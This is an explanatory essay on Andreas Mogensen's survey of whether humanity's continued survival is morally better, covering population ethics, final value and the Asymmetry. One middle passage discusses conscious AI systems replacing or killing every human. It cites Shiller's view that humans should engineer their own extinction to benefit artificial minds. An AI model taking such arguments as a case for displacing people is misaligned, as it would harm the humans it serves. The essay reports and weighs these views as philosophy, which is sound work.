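# Andreas Mogensen on the Value of Humanity's Continued Survival

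## What does Mogensen's paper ask, and why is the answer disputed?

Most people think human extinction would be terrible, and many philosophers hold that it would be far worse than the deaths it involved. But philosophers disagree about why, and some doubt that a world without people would be worse at all. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023), a long survey of the arguments, Andreas Mogensen asks whether it would be morally better for humanity to continue existing and, if so, how much better.

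Mogensen is a moral philosopher at the University of Oxford. He wrote the survey at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed at the end of July 2025. The institute published it in September 2023 as number 9 in that year's working paper series. The main text is 72 pages long. After an introduction and a section on what the question means, about half of it covers population axiology, the part of ethics that ranks outcomes as better or worse when they differ in who exists and how many people exist. The last twenty or so pages cover decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. Mogensen mostly leaves aside empirical questions, such as how long humanity is likely to last, and he admits that his choice of topics partly reflects gaps in his expertise.

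An abridged version of the survey's population section appears as the chapter "Would a World Without Us Be Worse?" in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The survey also uses ideas from Mogensen's paper "The Weight of Suffering", which the *Journal of Philosophy* published in 2024.

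### Why the deaths do not settle it

If a catastrophe killed everyone tomorrow, some eight billion people would die, many of them horribly, and this would obviously be bad. But Mogensen begins by pointing out that billions of people will also die if humanity survives. Practically everyone alive today will be dead in 120 years either way, and a great many will die early or in pain. Survival even adds to the number of deaths, since everyone born later will die as well. So the number of deaths cannot explain why extinction should be especially bad. The difference seems to be that if humanity survives, other people outlive the dead, and it is not obvious why that should matter so much.

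A catastrophe that ended humanity would do serious harm by cutting lives short, but a disaster that killed nearly everyone would do almost as much of that harm. The puzzle is clearer in a gentler case. Suppose everyone became infertile and the last generation still lived long, contented lives, which is a generous assumption because the last people would have no one younger to care for them. No one would die early, and the people who would otherwise have been born would never exist, so they would not suffer the loss. Anyone who still thinks this ending is a calamity has to explain why without appealing to harm to particular people.

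Later writers tend to start from a comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who did most to establish population ethics as a subject. Parfit asked readers to consider three outcomes. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert 2019) restates them as peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit ranked them in that order, from best to worst, and most people rank very similar cases the same way. He also asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the war that kills 99%, or the one between that war and the war that kills everyone.

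With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more, so the first step is 99 times as large as the second in present lives lost. Parfit still thought the second step was greater, though he expected most people to disagree. The survivors of the first war could recover and have descendants, perhaps for a very long time, whereas the second war leaves no one to have them.

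Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave British adults a version of the cases in which the catastrophe killed 80% rather than 99%. Of those who gave the expected ranking, only 23% judged the second step greater. The share was 50% in a group that the researchers reminded to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% in a group that read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long and far better future.

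So Parfit was right about most people's first reaction, but that reaction is a weak objection to his view, because many of those who had it seem not to have been thinking about the future. The result for the last group is also conditional, because those participants had to assume that the future would be splendid. Whether it will be is a large part of what philosophers disagree about.

### What the question compares

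Mogensen wants to assess what he calls "the value of the future", assuming that humanity survives. He compares two possible histories of the world that are the same up to now, one in which human beings die out by a certain date and one in which they do not. He sets aside the question of whether life on Earth has been worth it so far, since both histories contain the same past.

The date can be quite near. Assuming that humanity survives until 2200, for example, leaves open what happens afterward, so an assessment has to weigh every possibility by its likelihood, including a future that lasts for millions of years. Mogensen gives two reasons for choosing a date in the next few centuries. People have more control over survival in the near term, and the present era may be unusually dangerous. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is about threats to humanity's survival, argues that risk cannot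 stay at today's level for more than a small number of centuries, because humanity will either reduce it or succumb to it.

A harder problem is deciding which history to compare extinction with. The same problem arises for individual deaths. Suppose a young woman steps off the kerb without looking and a bus kills her. If she had not died that day, perhaps she would have lain in hospital with terrible injuries and died a few weeks later. On that comparison, her death deprived her of almost nothing, which is plainly the wrong result. The philosopher Jeff McMahan proposes comparing her death with a life in which the accident never happens, while keeping as much as possible of what came before it. Mogensen suggests doing the same for humanity. If an engineered virus killed everyone, we should compare that outcome with a world without the virus. Comparing it with a world in which the virus left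 a few thousand wretched survivors, who died out ten years later, would make extinction look like a minor loss.

The method is harder to apply to climate change. Much warming has already happened, and existing and planned fossil-fuel infrastructure commits the planet to more, so imagining a world completely without the threat requires changing actual history. Mogensen does not say exactly how much of the warming to keep in the imagined world.

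His choice of comparison also leaves little difference, for his purposes, between extinction and existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as a risk of extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse that people survive but from which civilisation never recovers. If the alternative to extinction is a world without the threat, that world also avoids many of these other catastrophes, because the same threats would have caused them.

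### What makes an outcome better

Much of the argument depends on welfare, which is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers dispute what welfare consists of (pleasure and the satisfaction of desires are two common answers), but population axiology can mostly proceed without settling this. It does need a zero point on the welfare scale. A life above zero is worth living, meaning that its good and bad parts taken together make it good for the person who lives it, and a life below zero is bad overall for that person. Whether a life is worth living in this sense doesn't depend on what the person is worth to others.

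A claim that one outcome is better than another is also different from a claim about what anyone ought to do. The standard example is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a sixth and sharing out the organs. Someone might grant that five survivors is a better outcome than one and still insist that the surgeon must not do it. Mogensen assumes that the goodness of outcomes has some bearing on what people should do, but he leaves open whether other things do too, and he discusses only goodness. So even a successful argument that the world would be better without human beings would not show that anyone was entitled to bring that about. Likewise, it might be better for there to be more happy people even if no particular couple has a duty to produce them.

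### Where the doubts come from

In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit returned to the value of the future and asked whether the good in the future would outweigh the suffering. He leaned towards thinking it would, and wrote that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good." Mogensen observes that this is much weaker than saying they will. Ord is also optimistic about what humanity could achieve but does not predict that it will achieve it, so a pessimist can agree with both about humanity's potential and still expect people to waste it.

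Other writers go further. David Benatar, who holds that coming into existence is always a harm, concludes that it would be better if there were no more people. Paul Taylor, who held that all living things have moral status, remarked in 1981 that the rest of the living world would probably greet the end of humanity with a hearty "Good riddance!" Todd May argued in *The New York Times* in 2018 that humans inflict so much torment on animals, with so little prospect of stopping, that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be a good thing.

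This last kind of doubt has force because Mogensen's question is about human extinction, but the value of the future includes what happens to every being that matters morally in its own right. He gives a mouse's pain no less weight than a man's if the two pains are otherwise alike. An engineered pandemic that killed every human being would probably spare most distantly related species, so it would change their lives without ending them. In an interview that Qureshi and Wiblin published for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Mogensen said in December 2025 that concern for farmed and wild animals drives most people who question whether extinction would be bad. He also thought it unclear that present trends would continue. Human beings came to reject slavery almost everywhere, and quickly in historical terms, so a similar change in the treatment of animals is possible. He still suspected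 that extinction would be very bad, but allowed that the objections should make people somewhat less sure of it.

### Why the explanation affects the effort

Mogensen distinguishes two main explanations among people who think extinction would be especially bad. The first is that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. This fits the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. The second is that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and that the right response to something with final value is to preserve it.

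Expected value helps explain how the two can recommend very different amounts of effort. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, give the example of a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Its expected value is 100 lives, so by this standard it is better than saving one life for certain.

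Now take a project that lowers the probability of extinction by some small amount *d*. If *S* is the value of the world given that humanity survives, and *E* is its value given extinction, the expected gain from the project is

*d* × (*S* − *E*).

Suppose *d* is one in a million. If only the eight billion people now alive are at stake, the expected gain is 8,000 lives, which a good public health programme might match. Bostrom estimates, conservatively in his view, that there could be 10<sup>16</sup> future human lives of normal length. If those lives would be good and their loss counts in full, the same reduction in risk is worth ten billion lives, more than the world's present population. Such reasoning leads some philosophers to put preventing extinction above almost everything else. But if the future would be bad on balance, *S* is lower than *E*, and a project that made survival more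 likely would have a negative expected gain.

Few members of the public seem to reason like this. In one of the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, American participants ranked reducing extinction risk sixth out of eight social issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In a separate experiment, a short course in expected value did not change how highly people prioritized it. These results are evidence of how people think, but they don't show whether the public is mistaken, because the large figure depends on the first explanation being correct.

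The second explanation gives no obvious reason to multiply by 10<sup>16</sup>. If what matters is the survival of humanity as a single thing of great value, losing a future with ten times as many people need not be ten times as bad. The two explanations may also lead to different practical advice. A well-stocked refuge that kept a few thousand people alive through any disaster might secure nearly everything that matters under the second explanation. Under the first, its value would depend on how many descendants those people had and how well they lived.

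## What would have to survive for humanity to survive, and is it valuable in itself?

On the simplest definition, humanity is the collection of living human beings, meaning members of the species *Homo sapiens*, and it dies out when the last of them dies. On this definition, a refuge that kept a few thousand people alive would save humanity. But Mogensen points out that it is already unclear whether Neanderthals and our other extinct relatives count as human, and that the far future may bring much harder cases.

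### Bodies and abilities

In *‘Humanity’* (2024), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns tests the simple definition with three catastrophes that leave human beings alive. In Last Man Standing, perhaps one man and one woman remain, able to feed themselves and have children but not to rebuild the population. In the Stupid Virus, an infection destroys everyone's ability to reason, ending complex language, art and science. In Hell on Earth, everyone lives a wretched life, for instance under a totalitarian world government. *Homo sapiens* survives all three, but she doubts that this would much comfort people who worry about extinction, which suggests that they care about something besides the species.

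She also discusses a subtler case from Johann Frick, who published a defence of humanity's survival in 2017. In it, human beings continue to exist, but each generation starts from scratch without knowing that earlier ones existed. Frick thinks that the species survives in this case, but much of what we mean by "humanity" does not.

Cases like these may lead us to define humanity by its abilities. Bostrom defines it as Earth-originating intelligent life. Ord normally uses the word for human beings, but says it should also cover any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to, because he wants to preserve the capacity to respond to moral reasons. On either definition, humanity could continue without any human beings.

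Finneron-Burns resists that result. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so humanity ends in all three of her catastrophes. To explain why the bodies matter, she borrows a distinction from Bernard Williams. It may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos which species does science and makes art, but it can still matter to us that ours does, because we feel kinship with our own kind.

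Including flourishing in the definition creates two problems, though. If billions of people were suffering under a world government, it would be odd to call humanity extinct, and odder still to say it had come back once the government fell. The definition would also settle part of Mogensen's question in advance. One way survival could turn out badly is that everyone suffers, and if we don't count that as survival, survival will look better than it is. It seems clearer to say that humanity survives in Hell on Earth and that this is a terrible outcome.

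Mogensen thinks the right definition of humanity's survival depends on why we care about it, and he sketches two possibilities without settling on one. Someone who wants to conserve humanity as a valuable thing that already exists will look for minds and bodies like ours, and may regard radically alien descendants as outsiders. Someone else may care mainly about the values that govern the future. Our present values are no doubt badly mistaken in places, but improving them may give a better chance of a good future than leaving it to nature or some other species. This person can accept very strange descendants if they "become alien for the right reasons", meaning that we could endorse the changes that lead from us to them, especially the changes in values.

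### When something else takes our place

Suppose that in the distant future no member of *Homo sapiens* is left. In one version, our descendants have gradually evolved into another species of the genus *Homo*. In the other, Mogensen's example, computers run billions of emulated minds derived from scans of human beings, each with a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. Whether either version counts as human extinction depends on how we define the term.

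| What "humanity" means | Another *Homo* species | Emulated minds |
|---|---|---|
| Members of *Homo sapiens* | Extinction | Extinction |
| Members of the genus *Homo* | Survival | Extinction |
| Earth-originating intelligent life | Survival, if they are intelligent | Survival |
| Human beings and any moral agents they give rise to | Survival, if they respond to moral reasons | Survival, if they respond to moral reasons |
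| Beings with minds and bodies like ours | Depends on how similar they are | Unclear, since only the minds are closely similar |
| Beings whose values changed in ways we could endorse | Depends on how the values changed | Depends on how the values changed |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Extinction, on a strict reading | Extinction |

The evolutionary version could happen without anyone dying early or any generation noticing the change. If the new species lived as well as we do, there would be no loss on the total view. The strict reading in the last row arises because Finneron-Burns uses "human" only for *Homo sapiens*, but even she presumes that most scholars of existential risk would see nothing particularly bad here, and she adds that the new species would probably have greater abilities than ours. But evolution does not guarantee greater abilities. Mogensen recalls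 the Eloi, the small, simple-minded people whom H. G. Wells's time traveller meets in the year 802,701, after humans have made life so easy that they no longer need their intelligence. If our descendants became like the Eloi, a great deal of value would disappear, whether or not biologists still called them human.

Whether it would be bad for the emulated minds to replace us depends largely on whether they matter morally. Many philosophers think a being matters in its own right only if it can have good or bad experiences. Others think any conscious experience is enough, or even preferences without consciousness. If the emulations meet none of these conditions, their world contains no more welfare than an empty one. If they do matter and live well, then on the total view the replacement itself is not bad and may even be desirable. Finneron-Burns cites Derek Shiller, who argued in 2017 that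 if artificial minds would have much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free up resources for them.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen would have objected, because he defended a kind of conservatism, unrelated to party politics, on which we should be biased towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Such a conservative can agree with Shiller about how happy the machines would be and still think it wrong to let them replace us.

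The definition of extinction can also change how people classify practical projects. In March 2025 the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, held a debate about whether extra effort would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by improving the futures in which we survive. *Announcing*, the post that introduced the debate, defined "our" as meaning Earth-originating intelligent life, because most of the value probably lay in futures with flourishing digital minds. The organisers accepted that, under this definition, it would not count as extinction if conscious AI systems killed every human being and went on to live good lives. Work to prevent such a massacre would therefore count as improving the future. This definition may be convenient for tracking total value, but it is far from what most people mean by human extinction.

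Mogensen suggests that these puzzles matter less if we ask only about survival up to a fairly near date, because the end of humanity and the end of *Homo sapiens* will then probably coincide on any reasonable definition. This helps with puzzles about evolution, which is slow, but less with those about machines, since Finneron-Burns cites scientists who think conscious artificial intelligence will almost inevitably arrive this century.

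### Valuing humanity for its own sake

Frick argues that humanity has final value, much as great works of art and natural wonders do, because human beings can use complex language, think rationally, respond to moral reasons, produce art and science, and have a sense of history. He holds that responding rightly to something with final value includes caring whether it continues to exist. Someone who appreciates the Great Sphinx of Giza, for example, wants it to last. Frick concludes that anyone who recognises humanity's value likewise has a reason to help sustain it.

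This argument doesn't require more happy lives to be better. We can want the Sphinx to last without wanting more Sphinxes. Frick uses this point against the view that the only reason to avoid extinction is to have more happy people. Suppose that many trillions of people live all at once and then humanity ends, or that the same number live equally happy lives spread over a much longer time. On that view, the two futures are equally good, whereas Frick can prefer the longer one. Mogensen agrees that this fits how most people think. They want humanity to continue indefinitely, but they don't want to fill the planet with as many people as it can support.

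Finneron-Burns thinks that Frick switches between valuing individual humans and valuing humanity. If the value belongs to individual humans, we could cherish those who exist and create no more, and humanity would die out because humans die, unlike the Sphinx. If it belongs to humanity, we would have to create new people after all. She compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. This comparison seems to help Frick, because a forester can replace dead trees without trying to grow as many as possible, and Frick needs only the same attitude towards people. But it leaves vague how many people make up humanity, just as no one can say exactly how many trees make a forest.

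A related view values rational activity, and holds that extinction is bad because this activity would stop. Owen Clifton criticised this view in a 2025 article in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, which Queen's University summarised in its announcement. Critics of utilitarianism often say that we have reason to make people happy, not to make happy people. Clifton argues that we likewise have reason to make people rational, not to make rational people, and he thinks this objection is even harder to escape than the one against utilitarianism. Frick partly avoids it because he values a particular thing that already exists. If rational machines replaced us, rational activity would continue, but Frick could still say that something precious had ended.

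Mogensen wants to know whether a world with humanity in it is better, which takes a further step beyond the claim that we should cherish humanity. Cohen thought that conservatism was incompatible with always choosing the best outcome, because it can favour keeping the less valuable of two things. Mogensen replies that Cohen confuses the value of things with the value of outcomes, and that we can rank whole histories of the world in a way that gives weight to how long valuable things last.

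Mogensen still thinks philosophers have overstated the case for survival based on final value. One of his reasons applies to those who, like Frick, want to combine that case with the intuition of neutrality, the thought that adding a person with a good life makes an outcome neither better nor worse. He argues that this neutrality can cancel out other goods, possibly including the good of preserving humanity.

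His other reasons concern whether humanity deserves to be cherished in this way. Cohen wanted to conserve things that are valuable on the whole, which excluded unjust social arrangements even if they had some good features. Mogensen argues that if the future would contain enough suffering for the total view to favour extinction, this would be strong evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole. He also cites Robert Nozick, who wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it would no longer be "a special tragedy" if humankind ended.

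Conservatives who think species and ecosystems are valuable in themselves have another reason for doubt. Over the past 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have been dying out at least as fast as animals did in the five great mass extinctions, and the losses could reach a similar scale within as little as three centuries. Mass extinctions also make room for new life, as when today's tropical rainforests arose after the asteroid impact that ended the Cretaceous, but Mogensen says this is little comfort to someone who wants to keep the particular species that exist now.

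The argument from suffering seems weaker if a thing can be valuable for its own sake and still do great harm. A tiger that has killed several villagers is no less magnificent, even if the villagers are right to shoot it. Frick could likewise say that humanity would keep its final value in a terrible future, but that the suffering would outweigh it. He accepts that sufficiently bad lives would outweigh or cancel our reason to preserve humanity, but then he needs some idea of how much suffering that would take.

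### How much could it be worth?

Fanciullo (2024) builds an objection on this need in *Why prevent human extinction?* He calls theories "additional value views" if they hold that humanity's existence adds something beyond the welfare of future people. Frick's view is one example. Samuel Scheffler thinks we have reasons to extend the chain of generations even apart from our personal attachment to it, and Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard think extinction would wrong past people who made sacrifices for posterity. The rival "welfare aggregation view" is essentially the total view.

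If extinction came as gently as in the case of universal infertility, Fanciullo expects both sides to prefer it to a future in which people go on being born indefinitely but every life is slightly bad. If every life were slightly good, both would prefer survival. If we then made the lives in the good future slightly bad, one at a time, survival would at some point stop being better than extinction. On the welfare view, this happens when total welfare falls to zero. If humanity has additional value, it should presumably happen later, because that value can make up for some suffering.

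A small example makes the problem easier to see. Suppose there will be 1,000 people, each with a welfare of +1 or −1, and let *V* be the additional value of humanity's survival. If *k* of the lives are bad, survival is better than extinction when

1,000 − 2*k* + *V* > 0.

Survival stops being better at 500 bad lives if *V* is 0, and at 550 if *V* is 100. Fanciullo presents defenders of additional value with a dilemma. If survival stops being better as soon as bad lives outnumber good ones, humanity's special value seems negligible. If the threshold is higher, they need a reason to choose 550 rather than 510 or 900, and he can't see what that reason would be.

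Defenders might answer that welfare and final value are too different to compare exactly. In Parfit's example, neither Einstein nor Bach seems to have been the greater genius, but they were not exactly equal either, because one more good paper would not have put Einstein ahead. Perhaps a future with slightly more bad lives than good ones is likewise neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Fanciullo grants that this is coherent, but thinks a similar problem remains, because survival must become definitely worse than extinction with enough bad lives, and we have no principled way to say how many that takes.

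The demand for an exact cut-off is not very damaging to additional value views. Fanciullo concedes that he has not shown them to be false, because *V* could have a correct value that we cannot know. Most people who think that equality or justice matters as well as welfare cannot give an exact rate of exchange either. Even the welfare view needs a way to weigh pains against pleasures, though it is simpler. A more serious limit is that a fixed *V* matters less as the population grows. A bonus worth 100 slightly good lives would hardly ever make a difference in a future with 10<sup>16</sup> people. Humanity's final value would have to be enormous, or grow as humanity lasts, to affect the assessment of a very long future.

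The other half of the dilemma rests on a confusion between when survival is better and how much better it is. Suppose humanity has a final value of one million, but only if total welfare is not negative. Survival would still stop being better once total welfare became negative. Until then, it would be better by at least a million, and preventing extinction would be far more important than welfare alone would make it.

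Fanciullo has since come to view theories with such conditions more favourably. *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) separates "outright" from "conditional" value views and concludes that the recent attacks cause trouble for the outright ones, while many conditional ones can avoid them. Fanciullo maintains that conditional views still face a challenge. The version just described is awkward because survival is worth a million with 500 bad lives out of 1,000 but −2 with 501, so a small change in one person's life eliminates the whole value of humanity. Defenders could avoid the sudden drop by letting humanity's value decline gradually as lives get worse, but they would then have to say how fast.

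## Is an outcome better if it contains more people with good lives?

A fixed bonus for humanity's survival makes little difference once the future holds enough people, so the value of a long future depends mostly on how we add up the lives in it. Mogensen surveys theories that do this in very different ways. To compare them, suppose that humanity will either die out gently or continue for exactly 100 more lives, 90 with a welfare of +10 and 10 with a welfare of −10. Everyone already alive and all animals fare equally well in both cases. Extinction adds no lives, so it scores zero.

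| Theory | What it adds up | Score of the 100 lives |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Each person's welfare | 900 − 100 = +800 |
| Critical-level view, *c* = 5 | Each person's welfare minus 5 | 800 − 500 = +300 |
| Critical-level view, *c* = 9 | Each person's welfare minus 9 | 800 − 900 = −100 |
| Only bad lives count | The welfare of people below zero | −100 |
| Average view | Total welfare of all lives ever lived, divided by their number | Survival is better if earlier lives average below 8 |

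### Totals, critical levels and averages

On the total view, an extra good life improves the outcome by the same amount however many people there already are. The best-known objection is that this view implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. For example, a hundred lives at +10 total 1,000, and 10,001 lives at +0.1 total slightly more. Parfit imagined such lives as free of suffering but containing only "muzak and potatoes". Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, report formal proofs that anyone who avoids the conclusion must reject some other principle.

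Mogensen thinks the Repugnant Conclusion may bear on extinction, because people displace wild animals. The numbers of land vertebrates fell by an average of 28% per species over about forty years. If those animals' lives are barely worth living, a few billion flourishing humans may be replacing far more lives that are only slightly good, which could be a loss on the total view. Mogensen does not try to work out whether it is. If most wild animals have bad lives, the decline counts in humanity's favour.

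A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount *c* from each person's welfare before adding. If *c* is zero, this is the total view. A positive *c* can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because lives below *c* count against an outcome. The 100 lives break even at *c* = 8. But if *c* is 5, adding someone at +3 makes the world worse, even though that person's life is good and harms no one. Mogensen adds that if *c* is high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, nearly all animals probably fall below it, so under this view emptying the planet of wildlife would be an improvement. Some defenders of the view propose a lower *c* for animals with less unified lives. But then a large enough number of ants with lives barely worth living would be better than any human population, so the view would again lead to the Repugnant Conclusion.

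On the average view, the value of adding people depends on how good past lives were, which nobody can now affect. The 100 lives average 8, so they raise the overall average only if earlier lives averaged less than 8. Parfit objected that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. Animals make the problem worse, since they account for nearly all the lives on Earth so far, and many of them died young and in pain. If the average so far is negative, even a future of mildly bad lives would raise it. Variable value theories multiply the average by a factor that grows with the population but levels off, so they resemble the total view when few people have lived and the average view when many have. Because so many lives have already been lived, their implications for extinction are much the same as those of the average view.

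Most population ethicists find it absurd that adding miserable people could improve the world. Mogensen and several colleagues found that non-philosophers comparing concrete populations tended to approve of adding such people when this raised average welfare. But when asked about it in the abstract, they mildly disapproved, with a mean rating of 3.31 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant neither good nor bad.

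### Equality and excellence

Prioritarians give a gain in welfare more weight the worse off its recipient is. They convert each person's welfare into a score that rises more slowly as welfare increases, then add up the scores. If a life at +10 scores 6 and a life at −10 scores −20, the 100 lives (90 at +10 and 10 at −10) score 540 − 200 = +340. Prioritarians are therefore more pessimistic than defenders of the total view. They still face the Repugnant Conclusion, because enough small positive scores add up to more than any fixed sum.

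Equality by itself can count against survival. Inequality can be measured by adding up the differences in welfare between every pair of people. The 100 lives include 900 pairs of one fortunate and one unfortunate person, each 20 points apart, so they add 18,000 points of inequality, while extinction adds none. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius suggests that relations of equality should count as good, in which case the 4,050 equal pairs among the same 100 people would count in favor of survival. Mogensen thinks the assumptions behind the case against survival are credible for anyone who values equality for its own sake. But few egalitarians value only equality, so this has to be weighed against other considerations.

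Perfectionists value excellence in pursuits such as art and science. Thomas Hurka argues that it is better to average excellence than to add it up. Mogensen illustrates the point with Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been a greater achievement if he had stopped after *Apocalypse Now*. A comfortable, mediocre future could likewise lower humanity's average, even if no achievement in it were bad. However, Hurka defines excellence as the full development of human nature, which creates a difficulty. If our descendants evolved to lose their higher abilities, they would not be failing to live up to their nature, so the loss would not be regrettable on Hurka's theory.

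### Does the Asymmetry make extinction desirable?

Scoring outcomes only by their bad lives comes close to negative utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total suffering, including the suffering within happy lives. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that negative utilitarians should welcome a weapon that killed everyone painlessly. Few philosophers now take the theory seriously, but many accept the Asymmetry, the view that adding bad lives makes an outcome worse but adding good lives does not make it better. Nils Holtug argued in 2004 that the Asymmetry also favours extinction, because some future people would surely be miserable. Their misery would count against creating them, and the happiness of the rest "would count for nothing."

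Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, replies that Holtug misunderstands the neutrality of good lives. Holtug assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad. That would be true if "neutral" meant "worth exactly zero", but it cannot mean that. Suppose one person exists at +5, and we could add a second person at either +5 or +6. If each addition left the outcome exactly as good as before, the two larger outcomes would be equally good. Yet the one with the second person at +6 is better for that person and worse for nobody. So defenders of neutrality should say that an outcome with an extra good life is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the outcome without it.

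On this understanding of neutrality, good lives can offset bad ones. Mogensen shows this with a three-person case, and the same reasoning applies to the mixed future of 100 lives. In a modest future, the same 100 people would each have a welfare of +1. Neutrality implies that extinction is not better than this modest future. The mixed future seems better than the modest one, because 90 people gain 9 points each and 10 people lose 11 points each, for a net gain of 700. If extinction were better than the mixed future, it would therefore also be better than the modest one, which contradicts neutrality. So extinction is not better than the mixed future, and Holtug's argument fails.

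But the mixed future isn't better than extinction either. If it were, a future with all 100 people at +10 would be better than extinction too, and neutrality rules that out. The Asymmetry therefore supports neither extinction nor survival here.

Neutrality can also cancel other reasons for survival. Suppose a person is at +5 and two changes are possible. In the first, that person rises to +6 and a second person comes into existence at +1. In the second, the original person stays at +5 and the new person also exists at +5. The second change gives a better result than the first, since welfare is higher overall and perfectly equal, but neutrality implies that it is no improvement on the original outcome. So the first change is no improvement either, even though it benefits someone and adds a good life. Mogensen therefore doubts that Frick's case for survival can be combined with neutrality.

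Benatar's case against coming into existence has a similar flaw. He holds that a life's pains count against starting it but its pleasures don't count in favour, so any life with some pain is worse for the person than never existing. He also accepts that a life with only mild pleasure would be no worse than never existing. But a life with great happiness in one period and slight suffering in another, say +5 and −1, seems better than a life with +1 in each. If so, the first life isn't worse than never existing, even though it contains pain. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that pain at one time can ever be worth bearing for greater happiness at another.

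### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

Mogensen's reply to Holtug assumes that large gains for some people can make up for the miserable lives of others. Anyone who denies this can still argue that the Asymmetry favours extinction. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) shows how two plausible premises lead to such a denial. They imply that some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes an outcome worse, however many wonderful lives come with it. Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion, and he wants to find out what we must give up to avoid it.

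One premise is that some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. The other is that enough lives that fall even slightly short of being worth living can outweigh any group of good lives. Mogensen also assumes that we can rank all populations, that the ranking is consistent ("at least as good as" is transitive), and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it.

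The first step in the argument is that a single tortured life must be worse than any number of mildly bad ones. If one tortured life were no worse than, say, 1,000 mildly bad lives, we could repeat the exchange ten billion times, and ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten trillion mildly bad ones. That contradicts the first premise. By the second premise, for any number of wonderful lives, some number of mildly bad lives would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than all those mildly bad lives, so it outweighs the wonderful lives too. If one of the ten lives at −10 were bad enough, even 90 trillion good lives in place of the 90 would not outweigh it.

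Giving up the assumption that we can rank all populations makes little difference. The argument then shows only that some fixed number of tortured lives can never be outweighed. But even if that number is ten billion, it is just one in a billion billion of the 10<sup>28</sup> future people expected on one estimate Mogensen cites.

Rejecting the first premise would most naturally mean accepting that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of unrelieved agony. Rejecting the second means accepting that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones could outweigh them. One version of the total view does this by giving each life two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy or meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains, and comparing outcomes by the second score only when they tie on the first. This could matter for farmed animals, such as the nearly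 nine billion chickens that American farms produced for meat in 2007. If those chickens' lives were only slightly bad, which many people doubt, the best human lives could outweigh them however many chickens there were.

Magnus Vinding replies in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's “The weight of suffering”* that someone who accepts the conclusion need not favour extinction. The conclusion compares terrible lives only with good ones. Someone can accept it and still hold that murder, violated rights and frustrated wishes are also terrible, so that a violent end to humanity might be worse than survival. Humanity might also eventually abolish suffering, or reduce it among wild animals. If sentient life died out and later evolved again, the suffering could resume with no one able to relieve it.

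Vinding's point about murder applies only if humanity's end is violent. If people chose to stop having children, nobody would be killed and few wishes would be frustrated, and Vinding doubts that this would be bad. His empirical points are more useful for Mogensen's question, which is about the end of human beings, not of all sentient life. But they support survival only as a way to prevent suffering, so the case depends on a forecast that humanity will prevent more extreme suffering than it causes.

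### An argument against neutrality

Mogensen defended the Asymmetry against Holtug, but he does not think it is true. In the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), he posted an argument against any theory of the good on which creating happy people is neutral. He thought the argument came from the philosopher Teru Thomas. It compares four outcomes, where # means that a person never exists.

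| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | # | # | 3 |
| B | 5 | # | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | # | 9 |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | # | 9 |

B looks clearly better than A, because it avoids a life not worth living and contains two extra good lives. The only difference between D and A is that D adds Person 3, who has a good life, so neutrality implies that D is not better than A. B and C are equally good, since each has one person at 5 and two at 2. If D is at least as good as C, it is also at least as good as B. In that case, if B were better than A, D would be too, which contradicts neutrality. Defenders of neutrality must therefore deny that B is better than A, which Mogensen finds absurd.

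His post contains two slips. He writes that D is better than C because it has more total welfare, but both total 9. The argument still works, because it requires only that D is at least as good as C, and utilitarians would call them equally good since they contain the same people and the same total welfare. He also writes that neutrality entails that "D isn't better than B", but the argument requires that D isn't better than A.

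A prioritarian would object that D is worse than C, because Person 2 loses the same four points that Person 3 gains and ends up much worse off. We can answer this by raising Person 3's welfare in D from 6 to 60, or higher if necessary, since neutrality implies that D is no better than A however good the added life is. The objection then succeeds only if no gain to Person 3 could make up for Person 2's bad life. But Mogensen's reply to Holtug relied on the same kind of trade, so those who reject the trade here can't use it to show that the Asymmetry doesn't favour extinction.

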